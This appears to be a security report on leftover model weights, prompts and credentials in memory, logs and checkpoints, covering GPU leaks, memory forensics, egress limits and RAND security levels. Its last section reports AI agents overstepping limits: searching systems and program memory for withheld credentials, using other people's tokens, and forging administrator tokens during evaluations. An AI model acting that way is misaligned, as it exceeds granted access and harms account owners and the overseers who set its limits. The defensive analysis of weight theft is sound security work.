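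Agents' work can also have effects long after a session ends. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, the median gap between one session writing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days. With a seven-day retention limit, the record of how the file was made would have been gone in at least half of these cases.

It makes sense to treat parts of the record separately. An organisation can keep basic facts, such as who ran which tool and when, for many months, because they rarely contain secrets. It can redact the text of messages, commands and tool output before storing it for everyday use. Where investigators may need the original text, the organisation could keep a separate encrypted copy for a few weeks and log everyone who opens it. Agents that debug failed jobs should get only the redacted version, since they rarely need a working password to understand an error.

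## Weights and prompts left in accelerator memory

When an agent's software sends tool output to a model, that output also enters accelerator memory, alongside the model's weights. Like main memory, accelerator memory keeps its contents until something overwrites or clears them, so both weights and prompts can remain there after the job ends.

### How weights get there and why they stay

A server copies a model's weights from storage into main memory and from there to the GPU. If the model is too large for one GPU, each GPU receives part of the weights, called a shard. The GPU reads the weights each time the model produces another piece of text but never changes them.

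*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the GPU's memory as a stable, read-only store of the weights. The service loads the weights when it starts and keeps them there until it stops, possibly millions of requests later, because reloading them would be slow. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* (2026) reports that the weights of GLM-5.2, an openly published model from Z.ai, take up 421 GB even after compression, or about 52 GB on each of eight GPUs.

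When a job ends, its memory becomes available again, and something should clear it before anyone else can read it. Who has to do this depends on who gets the memory next:

- **Another request to the same model.** The serving program is responsible, because the GPU's driver (the software through which programs use the chip) sees only one program and can't tell its users apart.
- **Another program on the same machine.** The driver or the GPU itself has to clear what the first program left.
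- **Another customer of a cloud provider.** The provider has to clear the whole GPU. It can't leave this to the departing customer, whose job may have crashed before cleaning up.

Prompts need to be cleared in all of these cases, but weights only in the last two, because every request to a model is supposed to use the same weights. The copies in main memory also need to be cleared.

### Models recovered from memory images

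Memory forensics, the reconstruction of programs and data from memory images, gives some idea of how much of a model someone could recover. Investigators developed it to examine models that had failed or been tampered with. A car, for example, may keep training its model after leaving the factory, so the developer's original file no longer matches the version that caused a crash. The only copy of that version may be in the car's memory.

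In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from images of main memory and GPU memory. The models classified photographs, traffic signs or film reviews and ran on TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common machine-learning frameworks. The researchers report recovering the models with 100% accuracy, and all 30 ran again in a new process.

To test whether this helps an investigation, the researchers planted backdoors in traffic-sign models, which made the models misclassify signs with a certain mark on them. Recovering a model and getting it running took up to six hours. The recovered models had exactly the same accuracy as the originals, and the backdoors worked on them equally often. A test that examined the recovered weights took about an hour and a half and found the backdoor in every tampered model, with four false alarms. A test that used only the model's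 inputs and outputs took between 41 and 58 hours and found none of the backdoors.

AI Psychiatry recovered a model's weights and structure but not its code, so a model with custom-written parts might not run again. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second tool, Zen, that also recovers the code. Zen compares the recovered model with a library of public models, identifies the one the developer started from, and finds what the developer changed.

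The researchers tested Zen on 21 language and vision models, including Meta's Llama 3. Zen matched all 21 to the right public model, even with up to 83.3% customisation. In a drone example, the memory image contained 59,054 functions, and Zen identified 342 of them as part of the model. It recognised the model, which had 9.3 million weights, as a modified version of YOLOv5, a public object-detection model. The researchers could then run the model and test it for weaknesses. This part of the method might work less well on a frontier developer's private design, which would have no match in a public library.

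Both tools need extensive access. AI Psychiatry needs images of both main memory and GPU memory, because GPU memory holds the weights but no record of where each part of the model begins and ends. Zen assumes an undamaged snapshot of a running machine's memory, a widely used framework, a known operating system and GPU, and no hardware encryption of memory. Encrypting the model's file doesn't prevent recovery, because the program has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

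Neither study tested a model as large as today's biggest. The models in *AI Psychiatry* had upwards of 94 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 17,000 times that number. Zen's sample came closer, but even the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, is about a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size. Fully recovering a model that large would also require images from several GPUs, as with crash dumps.

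The researchers captured the memory images while the models were still loaded. The results show that a memory image of a running machine can contain a working model, but they don't show how much of a model remains after its job ends.

### Data left for the next program

Besides its main memory, a GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory. This ranges from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. In *LeftoverLocals*, published in January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits reported that some GPUs didn't clear this area between programs, so one program could read what another had left. The program reading the data needed permission to use the GPU, but no special privileges.

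Local memory is small, but a model uses it repeatedly while answering a query. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT graphics card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time, or about 181 MB per query to a model with 7 billion parameters. From this data, the researchers could reconstruct the model's answers, apart from some missing, repeated or wrong words. To keep the demonstration simple, they had replaced one routine in llama.cpp, the program running the model, with a more typical version. They thought the original routine would leak the same information, but that recovering it would be more complicated.

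About 80 MB of the data leaked per query was model weights, which was enough to identify a published model but not to reconstruct one. The flaw put the text passing through the model at greater risk than the weights. An agent's output includes the commands it is trying to run, so an access token in one of those commands could have leaked this way.

AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, lists both data-centre accelerators and graphics cards as affected. AMD's fix is a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the chip's registers between them. AMD expects the mode to slow down machines where several programs would otherwise share the GPU, and leaves it off by default. A server with the updated driver can therefore still be exposed if an administrator hasn't turned the mode on.

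| Vendor | Status in January 2024 | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | Optional clearing mode, in driver updates from May 2024 |
| Apple | Some devices affected, including a MacBook Air with the M2 chip | Included in the A17 and M3 chips; at least one older iPad also appeared fixed |
| Qualcomm | Affected | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected, according to Google | Software update in December 2023 |
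| Nvidia and Arm | Not affected, according to the companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak seen in testing | None needed |

*Vendors' exposure to LeftoverLocals, from Trail of Bits and AMD.*

AMD released an update to isolate virtual machines from each other on its MI300X data-centre accelerator in May 2024, but the equivalent firmware for the older MI210 is dated June 2025. Both products need a further update to isolate programs from each other within one machine.

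It matters that Nvidia's GPUs were unaffected, because they dominate AI training. Trail of Bits suggests that Nvidia may have fixed the problem earlier, after academics found similar leaks in its products. Programmers using other GPUs could clear local memory at the end of each calculation, but Trail of Bits warns that the compiler may remove the clearing instructions, as it does with code that wipes passwords from main memory.

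### Other customers' prompts in Cloudflare's responses

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, which are unrelated to access tokens. For each token, it calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. Serving software stores these numbers in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache is divided into pages, and hundreds of requests may share one GPU's supply of them. The pages don't contain readable text, but a model that reads the wrong ones can treat another user's prompt as part of the current one. When GPU memory runs short, some software moves parts of the cache to main memory, as vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes, so prompts can be left there too.

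In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) disclosed that cached data had leaked between requests on Workers AI, the company's service for running AI models. Between 27 August and 9 September, 155 responses from GLM-5.3 contained data from other customers' recent requests, according to company figures quoted in Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026). Each was a response to a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, or roughly half a million English words.

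Cloudflare used one group of GPUs to read each prompt and fill the cache, a stage called prefill. The cache then went to a second group that wrote the answer, a stage called decode. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains how a wrong setting and a software bug combined:

1. Cloudflare accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the prefill GPUs had cache space for only 681,280. The company knew this before launch and expected SGLang, the open-source program serving the model, to refuse anything longer.
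2. SGLang did mark longer prompts as rejected, and replaced each with a placeholder of one token. But it then let the rejected request continue to the next stage.
3. The prefill GPUs wrote one page of cache for the placeholder. The decode GPUs read all the pages reserved for the full prompt.
4. The remaining pages still held data from earlier requests, because SGLang reuses pages without clearing them. The model answered fluently using that data, and the customer saw no error message.

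Serving software often doesn't clear memory pages, to save time. If SGLang had cleared the pages, the same bug would have produced bad answers without exposing anyone's data.

Another SGLang user had already reported on 6 July that rejected requests produced nonsense, but nobody recognised this as a possible data leak. Cloudflare's tests before launch checked whether the model responded and how fast, but not whether the answers made sense. Gadi Evron, a researcher at the company Knostic, reported the leak on 8 September. Cloudflare reproduced it the next day, took the model offline for several hours and corrected the setting.

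Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug deliberately, and the affected requests looked like ordinary use with long prompts. Digital Matters points out that Cloudflare's status page mentioned only "increased errors" at the time. Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, but didn't say in it whether it had informed the customers whose data had leaked. If a leaked prompt contained a credential, a customer who didn't know about the leak would have no reason to revoke the credential.

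Cloudflare has since tripled the cache space for prefill to about 2.04 million tokens and now compares cache size with the maximum prompt length before it launches a model. SGLang now rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. According to Cornelißen, SGLang's developers also found a related group of bugs. If a user cancelled a request while the prefill GPUs were still sending its data, the late data could end up in another request's pages. From early 2025 onwards, these bugs affected standard configurations with separate prefill and decode servers. Cloudflare recommends SGLang version 0.5.22 or later, although some of the fixes were due only in the version after that.

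In August, before anyone had reported the leak, Cloudflare described a safeguard for shared caches. Each page gets a tag that changes when the page is assigned to a new request, and the server stops any request whose tags don't match. In tests, this reduced throughput by less than 1%. It probably wouldn't have caught the GLM-5.3 leak, because the pages belonged to the new request and only their contents were old. A checksum, which compares the data sent with the data received, is better suited to detecting old contents. SGLang has one, but it is off by default and doesn't yet work with every type of model.

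### The cost of clearing accelerator memory

Clearing a whole GPU between customers should be quick. A current data-centre GPU can write several terabytes per second to its own memory, so overwriting 217 GB, one GPU's share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the earlier example, should take well under a second. Loading the next model takes much longer. But clearing conflicts with designs such as *Tangram* that keep inactive models in GPU memory. An operator can use such a design safely only where every program that might get the memory is allowed to read those weights.

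Clearing the cache between requests happens far more often, and so adds more overhead. But it adds only one write to a page that the GPU has already filled once and may read again for every token of the answer. Clearing similar data barely affected response times in the llama.cpp tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, though a busy data-centre server might slow down more. A provider could start with the services whose prompts are most likely to contain credentials, such as those that run agents.

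Memory clearing can be off without causing any visible fault, as with AMD's optional mode. Operators should therefore use harmless data to test whether clearing works, and repeat the test after driver updates. They should also test whether memory is cleared after a job crashes, since the program's own clean-up code may not have run.

### Confidential computing

Clearing protects memory only after a job has finished with it. While the job runs, the cloud provider's administrators may be able to copy the machine's memory, including the weights. Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep a machine's operator and other tenants from reading a workload's memory.

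Jain and colleagues describe how this works on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The hardware encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same protected group. It also blocks the cloud provider's software from reading GPU memory. But Jain and colleagues say the weights in that memory are not encrypted, because a GPU reads them so often that decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. They conclude that someone who bypassed the access controls, for instance by attaching equipment to the hardware, could still read the weights.

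This description of Nvidia's products comes from outside the company, and the details may differ between chips. An AI developer that relies on encrypted GPU memory should confirm them with the vendor for the exact GPU model it uses.

If the memory were encrypted, the operator could destroy the key when a job ends and make everything left in memory unreadable, as with cryptographic erase on a disk. If the hardware only controls access, the old weights stay in memory unencrypted, and the operator still depends on something clearing them.

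According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing adds a delay of about 10% to 20%, and most models run without this protection. It fails if any machine or accelerator that handles the model is unprotected. It also doesn't separate users of the same serving program. It wouldn't have prevented the Cloudflare leak, because SGLang had permission to read all the cache pages.

### Scrambling the layout of weights

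CloakLM, software that Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant to make a raw copy of GPU memory less useful. Serving programs normally place weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order, which makes the model run faster but also makes a copy of the memory easier to interpret.

CloakLM scatters the weights across the GPU's physical memory and shuffles the order of the model's layers. The serving program can still run the model as if the layout were normal. CloakLM also regulates traffic between the CPU and the GPU so that an outsider can extract less data through that connection. It needs no special hardware and works with the common programs vLLM and PyTorch. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, performance was close to normal.

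CloakLM's stated aim is to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret. It doesn't encrypt anything, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop someone who controls the serving machine's operating system or firmware. Anyone who can read the record of where the weights are can undo the scrambling, so operators have to protect that record as carefully as the weights. CloakLM covers models in use but not models in training, whose weights keep changing.

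CloakLM may make weights left in memory after a job ends harder to reassemble, because they are in scattered pieces. But nobody needs those pieces by then, and clearing the memory removes them completely.

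## What leftover copies mean for protecting frontier weights

Clearing accelerator memory removes the weights that a finished job leaves on a chip, but copies of a frontier model can also remain in forgotten checkpoints, saved jobs, memory images and dumps. How much each of these matters depends mainly on three things:

- Whether the copy is complete. A fragment may be unusable.
- How long it lasts. The next job may overwrite weights in accelerator memory within minutes, but a file stays until someone deletes it.
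- Whether it could leave the developer's network unnoticed. This depends on the copy's size and on whether anyone monitors the place where it sits.

### Which copies matter most

The table ranks four kinds of copy from most to least serious. The ranking depends mostly on how complete a copy is, because a fragment that nobody can use does little harm however long it lasts.

| Kind of copy | Is it complete? | How long does it last? | Could it leave unnoticed? |
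|---|---|---|---|
| Stray checkpoint | Yes | Until someone deletes it | Unlikely on a monitored network, more likely from a forgotten server (inferred) |
| Saved job | Yes, if it covers every accelerator that the model runs on | Until someone deletes it | Much like a checkpoint, though a search for checkpoints may miss it (inferred) |
| Memory image | Only if it covers every machine involved while the model is loaded | Possibly years, if investigators keep it as evidence (inferred) | Unlikely, because few people make or handle such images (inferred) |
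| Partial dump | No, it holds one shard or less | Until the next clean-up (inferred) | More likely, because it is smaller and engineers often move dumps around (inferred) |

*The order is a judgement. Entries without a label follow from how the files and tools work.*

Developers save checkpoints so they can load them again, so a stray copy needs no reconstruction. RAND warns about extra copies, but the real cases it cites all involve other kinds of data. In one, a thief stole a laptop onto which a US government employee had copied records of 17.5 million veterans and service members. In another, attackers used database backups that Uber had kept in a less secure environment. It is reasonable to infer that a stray checkpoint could expose a frontier model in the same way, but no such case is documented.

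A saved GPU job can include the weights too, as described earlier, but there's no published case of weights leaking from one.

The experimental evidence that leftover copies can expose weights is strongest for memory images. Researchers have rebuilt working models from them, though these were much smaller than today's largest models. But investigators make memory images on purpose, so a company should have far fewer of them than checkpoints.

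A partial dump is the hardest to judge. RAND considers it unclear whether 1% of a model's weights would be useful to anyone, but thinks that for some models 25% might already provide dangerous capabilities. One of 16 equal shards is about 6%, between these figures. A partial dump may also be urgent because it can contain a working credential.

Weights left in released accelerator memory rank below all four because they are usually incomplete, as in the LeftoverLocals tests, and the next job may overwrite them.

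### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It helps protect model weights because they are large. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 1 TB of weights. If the developer divides them evenly among 16 accelerators, each holds 62.5 GB.

Sending 1 TB (8 trillion bits) over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. RAND gives an example of a much stricter limit, in which a server holding weights can send out only 400 KB an hour.

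| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 285 years |
| One accelerator's share | 62.5 GB | 83 minutes | 18 years |
| An access token | 40 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 0.4 seconds |

*Transfer times for the imaginary model, assuming that nothing else uses the connection.*

The stricter limit protects the weights from theft over the network, even with a margin for error. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of its files. Sending out a tenth of this model at that limit would still take 29 years.

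At 100 megabits per second, copying out the whole model takes about a day of heavy, continuous traffic. That delay protects the weights only if a monitoring system detects the traffic and staff respond quickly. But 100 megabits per second is slow for a data centre. At 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy out the whole model in about 13 minutes, so the size of the weights offers little protection unless something restricts the traffic.

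Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how well such limits work in practice. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that needn't get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have many legitimate reasons to send data out of a research cluster, and someone has to check every exception.

An egress limit also covers only the network where the developer installed it. It doesn't cover a retired drive, a backup held by another company, or a dump that staff have already moved to a less protected system. Leftover copies can therefore weaken protection even when the limit works as designed, so developers need to know where the copies are before relying on the limit.

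Even networks meant to be completely isolated need testing. RAND reports that many classified government networks automatically check whether they can communicate with the internet. One expert put unintended communications on such networks at about 300 a year. A developer can run the same kind of check with harmless data.

### A leftover credential to the weight store

No workable egress limit can stop a 40-byte token, because a server must be able to send at least that much data to give a useful answer. Even the strictest limit in the table lets the token through in less than half a second. Scanning outgoing data for secrets is a separate control that may catch some tokens.

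A leftover credential to the weight store may matter more than leftover weights. A token is small enough to survive intact, and it works until it expires or someone revokes it. It also gives access to the full, current set of weights, in files that are ready to load.

This conclusion is an inference, since no public case shows a thief taking frontier weights with a leftover credential. It depends on what else protects the store. If a request needs a second person's approval or has to come from an approved device, the token alone isn't enough. An egress limit also helps, because a thief who reaches the weights still has to transfer them out.

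Someone who only wants to use a model may not need to steal its weights, because a stolen credential can be enough. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got a key to Anthropic's models by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform, not by finding a leftover copy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's report of the same name, the key worked for about two weeks and covered Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.

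### Leftover data in RAND's framework

RAND's 2024 study is the most detailed public framework for protecting weights. It sorts 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, into nine categories. Experts interviewed for the study helped estimate how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

The framework has no single category for leftover data. It lists stray checkpoints under ways of bypassing the main security system, exposed passwords and keys under misuse of existing credentials, and LeftoverLocals under attacks specific to AI. Discarded drives and the reading of memory chips after power loss are listed under physical access. A security team that assigns each category to a different group could easily leave nobody responsible for leftover copies as a whole.

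RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect leftover copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights where possible and log access to them |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only, manage encryption keys centrally, and either block unapproved copies or search for them regularly |
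| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Store weights in a few central locations and let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Enforce output limits in hardware, use confidential computing and test whether weights can get out |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Keep weights on a fully isolated network, except those in production use |

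*A selection from RAND's 2024 recommendations. Each level includes the measures from the levels before it.*

A developer has good reason to start by searching for stray copies. The experts largely agreed on what to do at level 2, which includes this search, but disagreed much more about level 4, which includes hardware limits on output. The search is also a precondition for storing weights centrally at level 3.

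For Level 3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, should have to approve each copy. It notes that many existing tools, including popular debugging software, give users full access to the weights and wouldn't meet this standard. These tools can also leave behind the dumps described earlier, so restricting them would remove one source of leftover copies but make some faults harder to diagnose.

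These levels are calibrated guesses. RAND presents them as a starting point for security teams and expects them to need correction. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024.

### RAND's extension to algorithmic insights

In July 2026, RAND applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors and defines five security levels. These levels build on the ones for weights, so a developer first has to protect the underlying model and then add further measures.

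Leftover copies are a harder problem for insights, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. An insight can therefore be as small as a credential, so it could fit in a log or an agent transcript and pass through any egress limit, but like weights, it can't be revoked.

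The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people and systems hold a complete insight. For leftover data, this would mean separating the logs and transcripts of different research teams rather than keeping them in a central store that every engineer can search.

### What developers publish about their controls

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress limits as one of more than 100 security controls. It reasoned, as in the calculation above, that because weights are large, unusual outgoing traffic can reveal a theft in time to block it. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It said the work had also improved its ability to detect attacks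 by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

By August 2026, Anthropic listed egress limits among ten controls for protecting weights. The others include two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on where in the cloud staff can store data, and hourly renewal of logins for powerful cloud accounts. Hourly renewal is particularly useful against leftover credentials because a login token from last week's log would no longer work.

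According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, though, the public version of the list leaves out caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six. The company's protections also aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new attack methods, because it believes no frontier developer can currently stop them.

OpenAI described similar measures in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its models broke into another company's systems. It is restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to approved destinations and monitoring them for signs of data theft and unusual volumes.

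Neither company gives a figure for its limits in these accounts, which is understandable because a figure could help an attacker. Without one, though, outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for a real model. A useful compromise would be for an independent reviewer to check the limits and publish only whether they are low enough.

There is less public detail on encryption and inventories. Anthropic's list of ten controls includes neither, although the company may well use both. OpenAI reports that it moved the checkpoints of the model family involved in the incident to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them with new keys. It doesn't describe a routine inventory of all its checkpoints.

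Encrypting every official checkpoint still wouldn't protect the decrypted weights in saved jobs and dumps, which need separate encryption.

### The checkpoint that OpenAI found six days later

OpenAI had shut down the known jobs using that model family and locked down its weights by 23 July 2026. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it describes as "low-traffic" and had identified after the lockdown.

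The checkpoint was still in service, so it wasn't strictly a leftover copy, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as stolen. But OpenAI's first list of copies was incomplete, even though the incident was serious and teams from across the company were responding to it. An unused copy would probably have been harder to find.

A checkpoint inventory is meant to prevent this. For each copy, it should record at least the model, the location, the person responsible, the reason for keeping it and the date for deleting it. Staff tend to forget to update the inventory, so the storage system should add an entry whenever someone makes a copy.

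The developer also has to compare the inventory with what is on its machines. The search should include any unusually large file that nobody can account for, not only files that look like checkpoints. It should also cover backups, the local drives of servers that cache checkpoints, and storage at every cloud provider the developer uses. This is likely to get harder as developers expand. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports the company's concern that it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

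An inventory is itself sensitive because it shows where all the weights are. Few people need to see the whole list, and agents that do routine work on the cluster generally don't need to see it at all.

### Whether intrusion and insiders matter more

One could object that leftover copies don't deserve this much attention, because a thief who has broken into the weight store, or an employee who already has access to it, doesn't need a forgotten checkpoint. On this view, developers should spend their money on ordinary security and vetting staff.

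The public record mostly supports this. RAND counted one known leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the other model. Both developers had deliberately shared the weights with outsiders, so searching for leftover copies wouldn't have prevented either leak.

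There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone stealing frontier weights from a leftover copy. But RAND's count ends in 2024, and the public record is incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Theft from a forgotten copy could be especially hard to confirm, because a developer that has lost track of a copy probably isn't monitoring who opens it.

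The broad agreement among RAND's experts about insiders, mentioned earlier, also supports this view. Some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access. Insiders needn't be the developer's own employees. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage, and argues that this promise has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all supply Anthropic with computing power.

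But attackers often use leftover copies as part of an ordinary intrusion. Leftover data can make a limited intrusion much worse, even if it is rarely how they get in. The attackers who took data from Uber's backups had to break in first, and the intruder who searched Cloudflare's wiki for secrets in 2023 was also already inside the company's systems.

RAND also notes that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. As developers strengthen their main weight stores, a forgotten copy becomes a more attractive target. A developer that still gives hundreds of people direct access to its weights should fix that first. One that has already restricted access has more to gain from finding stray checkpoints, but it should look for leftover credentials that open the weight store before it looks for checkpoints.

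## Cases in which AI agents used credentials they were not given

AI agents may find leftover credentials before their developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed cases in which agents used credentials that nobody had given them. Some of these credentials were leftover copies, while others were live (still in use by running software) or published (already exposed to outsiders).

| Case | Credential | Where it was | What it opened | Type |
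|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026 | Another person's GitHub token | Misplaced on a system that the agent could search | GitHub, under that person's name | Probably leftover |
| Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026 | A Slack token | On the machine the agent was using | A bot in the company's chat system | Probably live |
| Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, by April 2026 | Credentials for messaging, source control and Anthropic's API | Memory of running programs | Services that Anthropic had withheld from the agent | Live |
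| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | Hugging Face user tokens | Public internet | Other people's Hugging Face accounts | Published |
| OpenAI evaluation, 9 July 2026 | A login for a storage service | Public archive of pasted text | One customer's account | Published |
| OpenAI evaluation, 10 July 2026 | More Hugging Face user tokens | Public dataset | Accounts with permission to upload files | Published |
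| OpenAI evaluation, 19 July 2026 | Signing-key material | Shared cache that needed no login | Administrator access to a package repository | Leftover |

*"Probably" marks a judgement based on incomplete descriptions.*

### Tokens found during routine tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The company had warned that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking first, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. The American Bazaar, a news site, gives two examples from testing. In one, the model used a GitHub token that wasn't its own, and in the other it used a Slack token from its environment to reach systems it wasn't supposed to use.

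*Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a Papirus video about Anthropic's findings, gives the fullest description of how this happened. Someone at Anthropic asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking for a credential, it searched the system, found a token that another person had left in the wrong place, and used it. In the Slack case, the model needed information from an internal knowledge base but had no tool for reaching it, so it used the token to message a bot.

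These accounts are second-hand, so their details are less certain than those of the cases below. If they are accurate, neither task was related to security testing. An employee who found a colleague's token might have thought it odd to use it for a routine code change.

### Credentials in the memory of running programs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes more aggressive searches by earlier versions of that model. In several cases, they inspected the memory of running programs and got credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. These credentials were for messaging services, source control (systems that store code and track changes to it) and Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models.

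Clearing freed memory wouldn't have helped, just as it wouldn't have protected the passwords that NotPetya took. Preventing this kind of access means stopping the agent from reading other programs' memory, or keeping the credentials off its machine.

In one episode, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The agent said it didn't have the signing credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched files and settings for tokens, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Anthropic doesn't say whether this last attempt succeeded. The user hadn't told the agent to look for credentials, but the reply may have suggested that signing was possible.

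Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during this episode, using methods that link patterns of activity to concepts. A pattern associated with security risks and data leaks appeared early in the search and grew stronger as the search continued. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model registered its actions as possibly unsafe, but not as clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

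The researchers then changed the strength of a related pattern, for "unsafe and risky code", and reran the episode. Strengthening it moderately reduced the credential search, often because the model refused to continue. Weakening it also reduced the search, with the model trying ordinary ways of doing the task instead. So the search didn't depend on the model failing to notice the risk.

Anthropic says the final version of Mythos Preview is greatly improved. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, and nearly all, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, and Anthropic says the tendencies behind the incidents don't appear to be completely gone.

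Its automatic monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, including searches for Slack or GitHub credentials when the model had none. It found them mostly in earlier versions of the model and less often in the final one. Many failed, and none of those detected was subtle.

Even a rate this low can matter at scale. If a company's agents produced a million responses a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean up to 100 attempts a day. That figure includes every kind of attempt to get around a restriction, so the number of credential searches would be lower.

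### Tokens that people had already exposed

The incident mentioned in connection with OpenAI's checkpoint lockdown involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traces its agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens to training runs two months earlier.

On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face user's token, which was already public, to look for a file missing from its task. On 26 May, agents in a training run found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and run a small web application under other people's accounts. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in.

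In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether an agent can exploit software flaws. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access but got it through a flaw in a shared service. On 9 July, they found a customer's login for another company's storage service in a public archive. They used the customer's account for four days to store files, including more credentials.

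The next day, an agent found more Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. OpenAI counted 14, all valid. The independent review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that the same agent found two working credentials at about the same time. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also worked on the review.

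Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed tokens with flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its production systems. They took live credentials there and downloaded four private code repositories.

Better handling of memory or logs at OpenAI wouldn't have removed the public tokens. The accounts' owners could have revoked them, but only if they knew the tokens were exposed. A token can go unnoticed in a large dataset for a long time if the people who download the dataset never read most of it.

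### A signing key left in a shared cache

The clearest case involving leftover data happened on 19 July, inside OpenAI's network. It involved Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran it so that agents in isolated environments could install software without contacting the internet directly. Anyone who has Artifactory's signing key can forge login tokens, as with Microsoft's key in the Storm-0558 case.

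The case developed in three steps:

1. On 13 July, agents obtained an Artifactory signing key and used it to forge an administrator token.
2. Signing-key material from earlier agent activity stayed in parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. It was probably the key from 13 July, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. The same places held the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens.
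3. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found this material during a separate evaluation. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, which was to be OpenAI's next release, but its later training was different. Its agents could therefore benefit from a break-in they took no part in.

It isn't clear whether the earlier agents left the key on purpose. Agents had been using Artifactory to exchange tools and information, so some may have meant the key for others. Either way, the copy remained after the runs that created it had ended, in a place not meant to hold secrets.

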